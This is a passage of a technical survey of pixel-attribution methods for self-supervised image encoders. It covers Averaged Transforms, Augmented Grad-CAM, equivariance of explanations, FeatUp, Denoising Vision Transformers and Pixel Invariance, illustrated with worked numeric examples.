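The published implementation differs slightly from this description. Its weights run from 1.0 down to 0.1, so the last image still contains 10% of the original. It also skips the comparison at $\rho=1$, where the two images are identical and the cosine gradient is zero, so the average covers nine comparisons.

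The implementation computes the second gradient at each blended picture, averages the nine results and multiplies the average by the last blend. It then takes absolute values and keeps the largest one across the three colour channels at each pixel. The resulting map shows how strongly each pixel affects the similarity score, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score, or which colour is involved.

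Taking the absolute value after averaging also lets gradients of opposite sign cancel. A pixel with a gradient of +0.2 at mild strengths and −0.2 at strong ones gets a score of zero, even though the encoder responds to it in both cases.

The effect of multiplying the gradient by the image depends on the encoder. SimCLR's encoder takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero. Barlow Twins takes standardised images, with the average colour subtracted. In these images, zero is a medium tone and black is about −2, so a black nose that vanishes from a SimCLR map can stand out in a Barlow Twins map even if both encoders have the same gradient there.

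Two optional changes give the four variants that Sammani and colleagues test:

- Noise (N) adds random noise to the blended pictures, except for the first and last. The implementation uses a standard deviation of 0.15 for images with values from 0 to 1.
- Guided backpropagation (G) takes the place of ordinary gradients.

The preprint reports that adding noise and using guided backpropagation both give cleaner maps, but both options need checking when the implementation is run on other encoders. The implementation sets the noise level by dividing 0.15 by the image's range of values, whereas the SmoothGrad convention is to multiply by the range. The two agree when the range is 1, but for a standardised image spanning 4.5 units, the implementation adds noise of about 0.03 instead of about 0.7. The guided backpropagation option changes only ReLU modules, so a vision transformer without any returns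 ordinary gradients, with no warning that the option had no effect.

### Blending compared with a weaker augmentation

The method claims to average over strengths, so each blend should look like a weaker version of the same augmentation. For several colour changes it does, exactly. Brightness, contrast and saturation adjustments all have the form

$$T(I)=bI+(1-b)R(I),$$

where $b$ is the setting and $R(I)$ is a reference picture: black for brightness, a flat average grey for contrast, and the greyscale version for saturation. Substituting this into the blend gives

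$$\rho I+(1-\rho)T(I)=b'I+(1-b')R(I),\qquad b'=\rho+(1-\rho)b.$$

This is the same adjustment with a setting closer to 1, as a weaker version should be. Greyscale is the saturation adjustment with $b=0$, so its blends are partly desaturated pictures. When an augmentation combines brightness, contrast and saturation, each blend is also a combination of the three.

The match holds only while pixel values stay within the permitted range. Suppose an augmentation doubles the brightness of a pixel at 0.8. The result, 1.6, is clipped to 1, and the halfway blend is 0.9. A true half-strength version would multiply by 1.5, giving 1.2, which is also clipped to 1. Blends therefore keep detail in bright areas that a true half-strength augmentation would wash out.

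Other augmentations don't have this form, and some of their blends look nothing like a weaker version.

| Full augmentation | Halfway blend | Half-strength augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 0.4 | Brightness × 0.7 | Brightness × 0.7 |
| Greyscale | Half the colour | Half the colour |
| Hue shift from red to cyan | Medium grey | Yellow-green |
| Gaussian blur | Sharp picture under a blurred one | Evenly softer picture |
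| Solarisation (inverts bright values) | Flat grey in the inverted areas | Fewer values inverted |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | Two pictures on top of each other | One picture tilted by 45 degrees |

For hue, the error depends on the size of the shift. Red and cyan are opposite each other on the colour wheel, so an equal blend of them is grey. SimCLR's full-strength recipe allows shifts of up to a fifth of the wheel, which would turn pure red into a yellowish green, (0.8, 1, 0) in red, green and blue. The halfway blend of these two colours is (0.9, 0.5, 0), and the true half shift is (1, 0.6, 0). Both are orange and the blend is only a little darker, so the approximation is reasonable for shifts of the size used in training.

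Blur is a more serious problem. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels almost completely removes a texture, such as fine fur, that repeats every 3 pixels. A real blur of half that width leaves 11% of the texture's contrast, whereas the halfway blend leaves 50%. Even the last blend in the implementation keeps 10%. An encoder that recognises a dog by its fur texture could keep using that texture at every step, and the average would then understate how much the encoder relies on fine detail.

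The implementation also offers solarisation, which changes the value $p$ of each pixel it inverts to $1-p$. Halfway through the blend between the original and solarised images, these pixels all have the value 0.5, the average of $p$ and $1-p$. A white dog's face therefore becomes a flat grey patch, although its features are visible in both images. The similarity score may well be lowest in the middle of the range, where the augmentation is supposed to have medium strength.

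A single blend also covers only part of colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Each of these four settings can move in two directions, and the blend follows only one combination. A map for a brighter, redder copy covers many strengths of that change but contains no information about darker or bluer copies. Repeating the procedure for several random copies would cover more of the changes used in training the encoder.

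### How the average differs from SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over random noise at a fixed strength. The implementation compares the original with the most strongly altered copy 50 times, each time adding the same noise pattern to both images. Averaging over these runs smooths out the speckle of plain gradients in both maps.

Averaged Transforms does not remove the speckle from the first map. Since $z$ now counts strengths, write $e_1$ for the first image's embedding and $\hat e_1$ for the same vector scaled to length one. Averaging the cosine gradient over the strengths gives

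$$\frac1Z\sum_z\frac{\partial S_z}{\partial e_1}=\frac{\bar e-\bar S\,\hat e_1}{\lVert e_1\rVert},$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean of the altered copies' embeddings, each scaled to length one, and $\bar S$ is the mean similarity. To get from here to the pixels, the chain rule multiplies by the encoder's derivatives at $I_1$. The first image never changes, so these derivatives are the same at every strength, and so is any wobble in them.

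The first map is therefore the gradient of the mean similarity between the photograph and its altered copies. With ordinary gradients, an analyst could compute $\bar e$ first and get the same map from a single backward pass. COCOA would also give this map if the altered copies were the corpus and there were no foil.

The method therefore needs a way to reduce noise in its maps, but the N variant does this for only one of the two. It adds noise to the blended pictures but not to the first image. The second map is averaged over different noisy inputs, so it can become smoother. In the first map, the added noise only changes the target $\bar e$, and the speckle from the encoder's derivatives at $I_1$ remains. Adding noise to the first image as well would smooth both maps.

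With guided backpropagation, averaging over strengths is no longer equivalent to a single pass, because the signals it discards can differ between strengths. Removing these signals makes the maps cleaner, but it also means they are no longer gradients of the mean similarity.

### Strong augmentations dominate the average

A plain mean gives each gradient the same weight, but the gradients have different lengths. The length of the cosine gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{1-S_z^2}$, so a strength that barely changes the embedding contributes very little. The following example uses this formula rather than measurements from a real encoder, and assumes three strengths that differ only in similarity and have gradients pointing the same way.

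| Similarity to the original | Relative gradient length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 58% |

The strongest augmentation contributes more than half of the total, so the averaged map mostly shows the response to strong augmentation. Using more steps reduces this imbalance. If nine steps rotate the embedding by equal angles until the similarity reaches 0.6, the last three contribute about 51% of the total and the first three about 14%.

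The choice of maximum strength therefore strongly affects the map. If the table included a fourth strength with a similarity of 0.2, the fourth strength would account for 42% of the new total and the mildest one's share would fall to 6%. Two analysts who disagree about when an image becomes "distorted" could get different maps from the same encoder and photograph.

How the embedding moves determines whether averaging adds anything to a single comparison at high strength. If darkening pushes the embedding steadily in one direction, all the gradients for the first image point the same way, and averaging changes only the overall scale, which plotting removes. The preprint's benchmark scores for Averaged Transforms and for input times gradient are very close, as this case would predict.

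Averaging matters when different strengths affect different features. Suppose mild darkening mainly changes how the encoder represents the lawn, with a similarity of 0.9, and strong darkening mainly changes how it represents the dog's face, with a similarity of 0.6. A single gradient at full strength would miss the lawn. The average includes both but gives the face nearly twice as much weight as the lawn (0.80 against 0.44).

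An analyst who wants every strength to count equally could scale each gradient to the same length before averaging. However, at a similarity of 0.99, the gradient's direction depends on a very small difference between two embeddings, and scaling the gradient up would also amplify whatever is accidental in that difference. The noise variant also shifts the balance between strengths. If noise alone lowers the similarity of the mildest copy from 0.99 to 0.8, its gradient length rises from 0.14 to 0.60, but much of that gradient now reflects the encoder's response to noise.

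### How it differs from Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients along a straight line between two images. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, 2023) groups it with Blur IG as a path integration method. In Integrated Gradients, the line usually starts at a black image, whereas in Averaged Transforms it runs from the photograph to its augmented copy. For colour changes, the intermediate pictures remain recognisable photographs. This is an advantage because an encoder's response to a nearly black picture may be unlike its response to anything in its training set.

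The important difference is the final multiplication. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the change in each pixel. With the first image held fixed and the second moving along the line, the attributions add up to

$$\sum_i (I_2-I_1)_i\;\overline{\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_i}}=S(I_1,I_2)-1,$$

where the bar means the average along the line and the 1 is the similarity of the photograph to itself. If the augmentation lowers the similarity to 0.6, the attributions share out a loss of 0.4. Averaged Transforms multiplies by the pixel's value instead, and its attributions have no fixed total.

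For example, suppose an augmentation raises the left pixel of a two-pixel image from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the right pixel at 0.9. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in the left and right pixels, and let the similarity be $S=1-2.5(u^2-uv+v^2)$. The augmentation then lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.6.

| Pixel | Change | Final value | Average gradient | Integrated Gradients | Averaged Transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
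| Left | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Integrated Gradients assigns the whole loss to the left pixel, the only one that changed. Averaged Transforms also gives the right pixel a substantial score, because brightening it would recover some of the lost similarity. After the implementation takes absolute values, the scores are 0.60 and 0.45, so the two pixels look almost equally important.

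Both results are valid, because the two methods measure different things. Integrated Gradients shows where the augmentation's changes reduce similarity, while Averaged Transforms shows where the similarity score is sensitive to further changes. For example, converting a photograph of a brown dog on a grey road to greyscale changes the dog but not the road. Integrated Gradients gives the road exactly zero, but Averaged Transforms can highlight it, so it would be wrong to read the highlighted pixels as the ones where losing colour affected the encoder's output.

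The first map resembles Integrated Gradients even less. Its gradients are all taken at the same photograph, so there is no path to integrate along and no pixel change to multiply by.

Completeness can also hold for augmentations that a straight blend represents badly. The analyst would apply the augmentation itself at a series of strengths, multiply each gradient by the change in the image from one strength to the next, and add up the products. With small enough steps, the sum approaches the change in similarity. Blur IG takes a similar approach along a path of changing blur, so it would suit the blur augmentation better than a blend of sharp and blurred images.

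### The published example maps

The preprint's examples show the sequence of blended pictures above maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Averaged Transforms, all using guided backpropagation. The revision gives examples for colour jitter, greyscale and 90-degree rotation and compares the results with SmoothGrad.

Comparing Averaged Transforms with SmoothGrad cannot isolate the effect of averaging over strengths, because the methods also differ in their use of noise. SmoothGrad uses a single strength and many noise samples, while Averaged Transforms uses many strengths and, in some variants, a little noise. The plain gradient map is a better reference because it uses the same pair of images as the end of the blend and differs from the noise-free version of Averaged Transforms only in the range of strengths. The optional blurring of the finished maps also changes how they look. It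 spreads each pixel's score over its neighbours, so a smooth patch on a dog's head may come from scattered pixels.

For colour jitter, the blended pictures are close to real augmentations, except for clipping and large hue shifts. A difference between the plain and averaged gradient maps would therefore reflect how the encoder responds to milder versions of the same colour change. The examples cannot show whether a different random colour change would give the same map.

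For greyscale, the blend matches partial desaturation exactly, but the display leaves out the most relevant information. Suppose a pixel on the dog's coat has gradients of +0.3 for red, −0.1 for green and −0.2 for blue. These add up to zero, so the encoder responds to the pixel's colour but not its brightness, and more red would raise the similarity score. The implementation keeps only the largest absolute value, so this pixel looks the same as one where the encoder responds to brightness. Plotting the three channels separately, with their signs, would show whether restoring the coat's colour would raise the score.

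Rotation needs the most care. The preprint restricted Averaged Transforms to augmentations that leave every pixel in place, such as colour jitter, greyscale and blur, so that the analyst could follow a pixel from one strength to the next. The revision drops that restriction in its 90-degree example. The usual blend fades out the upright dog while fading in a dog lying on its side, so at every intermediate step the encoder receives both images overlaid, which no rotation angle produces.

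The second map then mixes up positions. Suppose the dog's ear is in the top left corner of the upright picture, which is rotated clockwise. In the early steps, that corner still shows mostly the ear, so the gradient there describes the ear. At the end, the method multiplies that gradient by the pixels of the nearly complete rotated picture, where the top left corner contains whatever was at the bottom left of the original. If that was a dark shadow, the ear's contribution almost disappears, and if it was a bright patch of lawn, the ear's contribution appears on the lawn.

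The map for the upright photograph avoids this problem because the photograph's pixels never move. It shows which parts of the dog affect the match with a series of double exposures. The strongest steps dominate, so the map mostly reflects the match with the rotated picture.

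## Averaging over transformations that move pixels

Rotation mixes up positions in Averaged Transforms. The same problem affects any method that averages attribution maps at fixed pixel positions, and crops, flips and shifts also cause it.

The remedy is to move each map back before averaging. Let $M(I)$ be the attribution map of image $I$, and $t_1,\dots,t_L$ the transformations. The analyst transforms the image, computes its map, applies the inverse transformation to the map, and averages the results:

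$$\bar M(I)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}t_l^{-1}\Big(M\big(t_l(I)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a 3 by 3 map gives a dog's ear, in the top left corner, a score of 9, and the map of the horizontally flipped photograph gives it 7:

$$M(I)=\begin{pmatrix}9&1&0\\2&4&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M(t(I))=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&7\\0&4&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging at fixed positions gives the left matrix below. Flipping the second map back first gives the right one.

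$$\begin{pmatrix}4.5&2&3.5\\1&4&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}8&2&0\\2&4&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has a second "ear" in the top right corner, where the photograph shows only background.

When the score is similarity to a reference embedding, the analyst transforms the image being explained and keeps the reference fixed. If the analyst recomputed the reference from each transformed copy, every copy would be compared with itself and the gradient of the cosine similarity would be zero.

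Crops need two adjustments, because a crop discards pixels and enlarges the rest. Each pixel's average should include only the crops that contain it, so pixels near the edge of the photograph usually have fewer maps to average. Enlargement also splits each original pixel's gradient among several pixels. If a crop covers a quarter of the photograph, each original pixel becomes about four. Shrinking the map back should add those four values together, because averaging them would give the crop a quarter of its proper weight.

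The analyst also has to decide how far to rotate or shift the image. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), which compares maps for 500 ImageNet photographs, chose each augmentation's range so that classification performance fell by 10%. For an encoder without classes, the limit could instead be a fixed drop in similarity to the original photograph.

### Augmented Grad-CAM

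Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues (2020) sharpened Grad-CAM's coarse maps in *Augmented Grad-CAM* by combining maps from rotated and shifted copies of each photograph. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes how an object falls across the cells of the map's grid, so many shifted maps together contain finer detail than any one of them. They computed 100 maps per photograph, one from the original and 99 from copies rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels.

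They then looked for one high-resolution map $h$ that could have produced all 100 coarse maps $g_l$:

$$\min_h\;\frac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert DA_lh-g_l\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Here $A_l$ moves the map in the same way as the image, and $D$ shrinks it to the coarse grid. $\mathrm{TV}(h)$ adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat areas with sharp edges. The last term keeps the solution stable. Morbidelli and colleagues set $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by eye on five images.

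They compared this with simpler ways of combining the maps, using a supervised VGG-16 classifier on ImageNet's localisation test. For each map, they kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

| Map | Top-1 localisation error (%) | Top-5 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single Grad-CAM | 59.08 | 49.74 |
| Average after moving maps back | 59.64 | 50.25 |
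| Maximum after moving maps back | 58.17 | 48.59 |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | 57.25 | 47.47 |

The plain average did slightly worse than a single map. Rotation and interpolation may blur the maps and shift the 15% boundary, while taking the maximum keeps a region that only some copies highlight. The test scores how well boxes match the object, so a map that correctly shows the classifier relied on the background could score poorly.

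The method assumes that all the copies share a single underlying map. This is reasonable if the maps differ because the object falls differently on the grid, but it fails if the network uses the dog's face in one copy and its legs in another. The leftover error $\lVert DA_lh-g_l\rVert$ would help reveal such a failure, since it would stay large for copies that don't fit the common map.

Morbidelli and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of defects on silicon wafers, using rotations through any angle. On one wafer with two scratches, the single map missed one scratch, while the maximum and the high-resolution map each covered both. Augmented Score-CAM later applied the same idea to Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that Augmented Score-CAM improved on the original in human preference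 and in overlap with the object.

### When a map should move with its image

If flipping an image leaves a model's output unchanged, a faithful map should flip with the image. This property is called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure it over a group $\mathcal G$ of transformations, meaning a set that contains the inverse of each member and every combination of members:

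$$\mathrm{Equiv}(M,I)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal G}\cos\Big(M\big(t(I)\big),\,t\big(M(I)\big)\Big).$$

A score of 1 means the map always moves exactly with the image. In the 3 by 3 example, the group consists of the flip and leaving the image alone. The cosines are 0.96 and 1, so the score is 0.98.

Plain gradients pass this test exactly if the model is exactly invariant and the transformation only rearranges pixels. Write the transformation as a permutation matrix $P$. Differentiating $s(PI)=s(I)$ gives $P^\top\nabla s(PI)=\nabla s(I)$, and since $P^\top=P^{-1}$,

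$$\nabla s(PI)=P\,\nabla s(I).$$

Integrated Gradients and occlusion also pass if the transformation leaves their baseline image unchanged, as a flip does with a black image. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation use random baselines, and both failed in the experiments. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested small pictures of clothing on a network whose output stays exactly the same when an image shifts and wraps around its edges. When they shifted a picture of a T-shirt, Gradient Shap produced a clearly different map even though the network's probability had not changed.

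Self-supervised encoders learn their invariance from augmented examples, so it is only approximate. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested approximate invariance in supervised networks. They removed the layer that guaranteed invariance and trained on randomly shifted images instead. The network's predictions were almost invariant, but the equivariance of its attribution maps fell substantially. In a separate network designed for rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance.

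A term such as $0.01\sin(100x)$ changes a score by at most 0.02, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. An encoder can therefore give a photograph and its flipped copy nearly identical embeddings even though their gradient maps disagree, so high similarity between two views is not evidence that one map describes both.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose averaging explanations over the group, but their formula, $\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_t M(t(I))$, has no inverse step. It suits explanations without positions, such as a list of concepts present in the image. For a pixel map it would produce the false second ear. The version with the inverse step makes any pixel map equivariant when it covers the whole group. Moving the image by $u$ first, and writing $r=tu$, gives

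$$\bar M(uI)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{t}t^{-1}M(tuI)=u\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{r}r^{-1}M(rI)=u\,\bar M(I).$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their version on concept explanations for heartbeats and clothing pictures. Invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations and became perfect once the average covered the whole group. Mathematically, averaging over the whole group always gives perfect invariance, even for an explanation unrelated to the model. They therefore recommend averaging only when the model itself is invariant, and prefer methods that need no averaging.

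### Explaining the encoder or an average of encoders

For gradients, moving maps back and averaging them has an exact meaning. Define a new score as the mean over the transformed copies, $\bar s(I)=\frac1L\sum_l s(P_lI)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\bar s(I)=\frac1L\sum_l P_l^{-1}\,\nabla s(P_lI),$$

which is the averaged map. If $s$ is the cosine with a fixed reference, $\bar s$ is the dot product of the reference, scaled to length one, with

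$$\bar f(I)=\frac1L\sum_l\frac{f(P_lI)}{\lVert f(P_lI)\rVert}.$$

The averaged map therefore explains $\bar f$, an encoder that embeds every transformed copy of the image and averages the results. The same holds for input times gradient, and for Integrated Gradients with a baseline that the transformations leave unchanged. For Grad-CAM it holds only approximately, because Grad-CAM discards negative values before averaging.

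The averaged encoder can behave differently from the original. Suppose the original gives a dog picture a similarity of 0.9 to some reference and gives its mirror image 0.5. The averaged encoder gives both 0.7, so it is invariant to flips even though the original is not. An analyst looking for the original encoder's left-right bias would not find it in the averaged map.

If the encoder is exactly invariant, all the gradient maps agree once moved back, so averaging changes a map only when the encoder responds differently to different copies. Some systems average the embeddings of several crops before searching or classifying, and for them $\bar f$ is the encoder in use. In other cases, the caption should state that the map describes mean behaviour over a named set of transformations.

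A mean attribution map can also suggest that an encoder uses features together when it never does. If one encoder recognises a dog by its face when the dog looks left and by its tail when the dog looks right, the mean can highlight both features, just as it would for an encoder that always uses both.

| Encoder | Face and tail, looking left | Face and tail, looking right | Mean | Standard deviation |
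|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between them | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Always uses both | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

The encoders have identical mean maps and differ only in spread, so an analyst should also publish a map of each pixel's standard deviation across the moved-back maps. This deviation is different from the spread across random masks, which comes from hiding content. Where the deviation is large, separate means for flips, rotations and crops may show which transformation changes which pixels affect the encoder's output.

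Some of the spread comes from the procedure rather than the encoder. Rotating a map by 20 degrees and back blurs it through interpolation, and shifting an image across Grad-CAM's grid changes the map even if the encoder uses the same features. Applying the rotation and its inverse to a single finished map shows how much of the spread is due to interpolation.

### Averaging the features of patches

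Many encoders also give an embedding for each region of the image, so analysts can combine these features across copies before they compute any map. *FeatUp* (2024) does this to recover fine detail. It slightly pads, zooms, crops or flips the photograph, runs the encoder on each copy, and learns a high-resolution grid of features $F$ that reproduces all the coarse outputs:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left[\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\big\lVert f(t(I))-D(t(F))\big\rVert^2+\log\sigma_t\right].$$

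This objective resembles that of Augmented Grad-CAM, but it uses features instead of maps and a learned shrinking operation $D$. The uncertainty $\sigma_t$ varies by position, so the fit can give less weight to features that no single high-resolution grid explains. One version of FeatUp trains a general upsampler that works in a single pass, and the other, called implicit, fits a small network to each photograph.

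*FeatUp* reports tests that enlarge a small vision transformer's 14 by 14 feature grid to 224 by 224. Average Drop scores class attribution maps, and lower is better. The segmentation score is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, and higher is better.

| Features | Average Drop | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 10.69 | 40.65 |
| Ordinary interpolation | 10.24 | 42.40 |
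| FeatUp, single pass | 9.83 | 43.41 |
| FeatUp, implicit | 8.84 | 47.37 |

Both versions also use the photograph's colours to place boundaries, so a crisp outline around a dog in the resulting map does not prove that the encoder located the dog that precisely. The same caution applies to newer upsamplers that use the image as a guide. *AnyUp* (2025) presents an upsampler that works with encoders it was not trained on.

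*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses moved copies of an image to separate what a patch shows from where it is. Vision transformers add a position signal to each patch, and Yang and colleagues found grid-like patterns in the output that stayed in place when the picture changed. DINOv2 produced similar patterns from a blank input, but a DINOv2 model trained without position signals did not have them.

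A two-patch example shows how moving the image separates the effect of content from the effect of position. Suppose an ear has the value 5, grass has the value 2, and the encoder adds 4 to whichever patch is on the left.

| View | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ear, 5 + 4 = 9 | Grass, 2 |
| Flipped | Grass, 2 + 4 = 6 | Ear, 5 |

Averaging after moving the patches back gives 7 for the ear and 4 for the grass, and the difference of 3 is the true difference in content. Averaging at fixed positions gives 7.5 on the left and 3.5 on the right. This difference of 4 is the position effect, so averaging at fixed positions is the right way to find artefacts, although it ruins an attribution map.

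Random crops do not balance positions so neatly, since a patch at the photograph's left edge rarely appears on the right of a crop. Yang and colleagues therefore fit both parts together. For patch $i$ of view $l$, which shows location $c_l(i)$ of the photograph, they write

$$y_l(i)\approx F\big(c_l(i)\big)+G(i)+\Delta_l(i),$$

where $F$ is content, $G$ is an artefact shared by all views, and the small residual $\Delta$ covers interactions between the two. They fit this to 768 crops and flips of each photograph, which takes 100 to 160 seconds. To test the parts, they labelled each pixel by its nearest neighbours among known examples. Overlap with the true regions was 65.35% for raw DINOv2 features, 67.81% with content fitted alone, 70.82% with the artefact term and 70.94% with the residual as well. Combining views helps, but modelling the artefact explicitly adds more.

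The content features also depended less on position. On a statistical measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.22 for DINOv2 and from 0.34 to 0.06 for the supervised DeiT-III. To avoid the slow fit, Yang and colleagues trained one extra transformer block on 10,000 cleaned images to predict the cleaned features directly. The block raised DINOv2's segmentation overlap with a linear classifier from 83.60% to 84.84%.

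Removing position does not always help. Object detectors trained on the cleaned features did no better until Yang and colleagues added back a fixed position signal, because detection needs position information that the encoder had been supplying. An attribution map made from cleaned features omits that information, so it describes the encoder and the denoiser together.

The cause of the artefacts is also in dispute. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) attributes them to patches with unusually large embeddings, which the model reuses for internal computation because they show little of interest. It proposes training with extra tokens, called registers, that the model can use for this computation instead, and reports that they remove the artefacts entirely. Yang and colleagues found artefacts in smaller models that lack these large embeddings, and weak artefacts in DINOv2 with registers.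 Denoising raised that model's segmentation overlap from 83.64% to 84.50%, so registers probably solve only part of the problem.

DINOv3 instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers (rotary encoding). *What DINO saw* (2026) describes this as ostensibly a way to keep position out of the features. To reduce positional bias, it proposes ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between patches. Yang and colleagues had suggested both approaches, but they found artefacts in EVA-02, which uses rotary encoding. EVA-02 learned from CLIP's already noisy features, so it is a poor test of rotary encoding. An analyst can check a new encoder by averaging its patch embeddings at each position over many randomly cropped and flipped photographs. Small random crops scatter the subjects, which tend to sit near the centre of a photograph, so any strong grid pattern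 that remains after averaging comes from position.

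## Fitting a linear model to find each pixel's invariance

Pixel Invariance alters a photograph many times, records how similar each copy's embedding remains to the original's, and fits a linear model that predicts this similarity from the copy's pixels. The model's weights form the attribution map. The method needs only a similarity score for each copy, whereas the averaging methods need a gradient or a finished attribution map for each one. Sammani and colleagues proposed Pixel Invariance in their June 2022 preprint but left it out of the December 2023 revision.

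### The procedure

1. Make 1,000 copies of the photograph. Each copy has an 80% chance of colour jitter, a 20% chance of conversion to greyscale and a 50% chance of random erasing, which covers a random rectangle.
2. Run the encoder on the original and on each copy $m$, and record the cosine $s_m$ between the two embeddings.
3. Shrink each copy to 64 by 64 pixels and write its colour values as a list $x_m$ of $64\times64\times3=12{,}288$ numbers.
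4. Fit a linear model that predicts $s_m$ from $x_m$.
5. Put the weights back in their places in the grid and display them.

A sigmoid function keeps the model's prediction between 0 and 1:

$$\hat s_m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x_m+b)}}.$$

The fit then minimises the cross-entropy between predicted and recorded similarities, plus an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\;-\frac1{1000}\sum_{m}\big[s_m\log\hat s_m+(1-s_m)\log(1-\hat s_m)\big]+0.2\sum_i|w_i|.$$

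The linear model also receives the original photograph. Since the original is the same in all 1,000 samples, it can only shift every prediction by the same amount, and the constant $b$ includes that shift. The regression therefore learns from differences between the copies.

Shrinking the copies reduces the number of weights from 150,528 to 12,288. This probably loses little useful information, because colour changes and large erased rectangles remain visible at low resolution. The preprint gives a running time of about 18 seconds per image on a GTX 1060, an older consumer graphics card.

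### Brightness in place of presence

Pixel Invariance resembles LIME, but its inputs are colour values, while LIME's inputs record only whether each patch of the image is visible (1) or hidden (0). A weight therefore means something different in each method.

Suppose erasing a pixel lowers the similarity by $\beta$. The pixel has the value $I_i$ when visible and the fill colour $c$ when erased. A linear model must therefore turn a change of $I_i-c$ in the input into a change of $\beta$ in the output, which gives the weight

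$$w_i=\frac{\beta}{I_i-c}.$$

The table shows the weights of two pixels that matter equally to the encoder, each with $\beta=0.3$. It ignores the sigmoid and the penalty.

| Input to the linear model | Weight of a light pixel (0.9) | Weight of a dark pixel (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or hidden, as in LIME | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colour value, black fill (0) | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Colour value, grey fill (0.5) | 0.75 | −1.00 |
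| Colour value, white fill (1) | −3.00 | −0.38 |

With a grey fill, the two pixels get weights of opposite sign. Contrast changes have a similar effect because raising the contrast makes light pixels lighter and dark pixels darker. Multiplying each weight by $I_i-c$ would bring every row back to 0.30, at least for the effects of erasing.

Multiplying by $I_i-c$ would also connect the map to Integrated Gradients, which is better understood. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble the Integrated Gradients attributions summed over each patch. Those attributions include the factor $I_i-c$ when the baseline is the fill colour. The raw weights of Pixel Invariance lack that factor, so they are closer to an average gradient than to a pixel's share of the similarity.

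Colour changes are also hard to capture with a linear model, because the similarity is highest for the unaltered photograph and usually falls when the photograph becomes either darker or brighter. If brightness factors of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give similarities of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, the best straight line through them is flat. The model would then show no effect of brightness, although the encoder responds to both darkening and brightening. It can show an effect only when the similarity falls more in one direction than in the other. LIME avoids this problem because the unaltered image, with every patch visible, is at one end of its range.

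### 12,288 weights from 1,000 copies

A set of 1,000 copies is too small to determine 12,288 weights. The differences between the copies span at most 999 directions, which leaves at least 11,289 directions in which the weights could change without altering any prediction. Many maps therefore fit the similarities equally well, and which one the fit produces depends on the penalty and the optimiser.

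The copies also contain less information about individual pixels than their number suggests. About half of them have no erased rectangle. Apart from hue shifts and clipping, colour jitter and greyscale conversion turn the photograph $I$ into

$$\alpha I+\beta' G+\gamma\mathbf 1,$$

where $G$ is its greyscale version, $\mathbf 1$ is a uniform picture, and the three coefficients vary from copy to copy. The linear model's output for such a copy depends on only three sums: $w^\top I$, $w^\top G$ and the total of the weights. These 500 or so copies say almost nothing about which pixels matter, so the spatial detail has to come mainly from about 500 random rectangles.

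When several maps fit equally well, the L1 penalty favours the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to put the weight on the brightest pixels. Suppose a photograph shows a dark bird (0.2) against a light sky (0.8), and the encoder stops detecting the bird as the picture darkens. The linear model has to reproduce a fall of 1 in the sigmoid's input as the brightness factor goes from 1 to 0. It could give the bird a weight of $1/0.2=5$ or the sky a weight of $1/0.8=1.25$. At 0.2 per unit of weight, the penalty is 1.0 for the bird and 0.25 for the sky. The model therefore gives the weight to the sky, even though the bird caused the loss of similarity.

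The strength of the penalty is also hard to interpret without the code. Start from a map of zeros, where the best constant prediction is the average similarity. The cross-entropy's slope for weight $i$ is then minus the covariance between similarity and that pixel's value. If the formula above applies as written, with a free constant, the map stays at zero unless

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(s,x_i)|>0.2$$

for at least one pixel. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If similarities vary by 0.15 and pixel values by 0.25, it is at most 0.0375, and the exact solution is an empty map.

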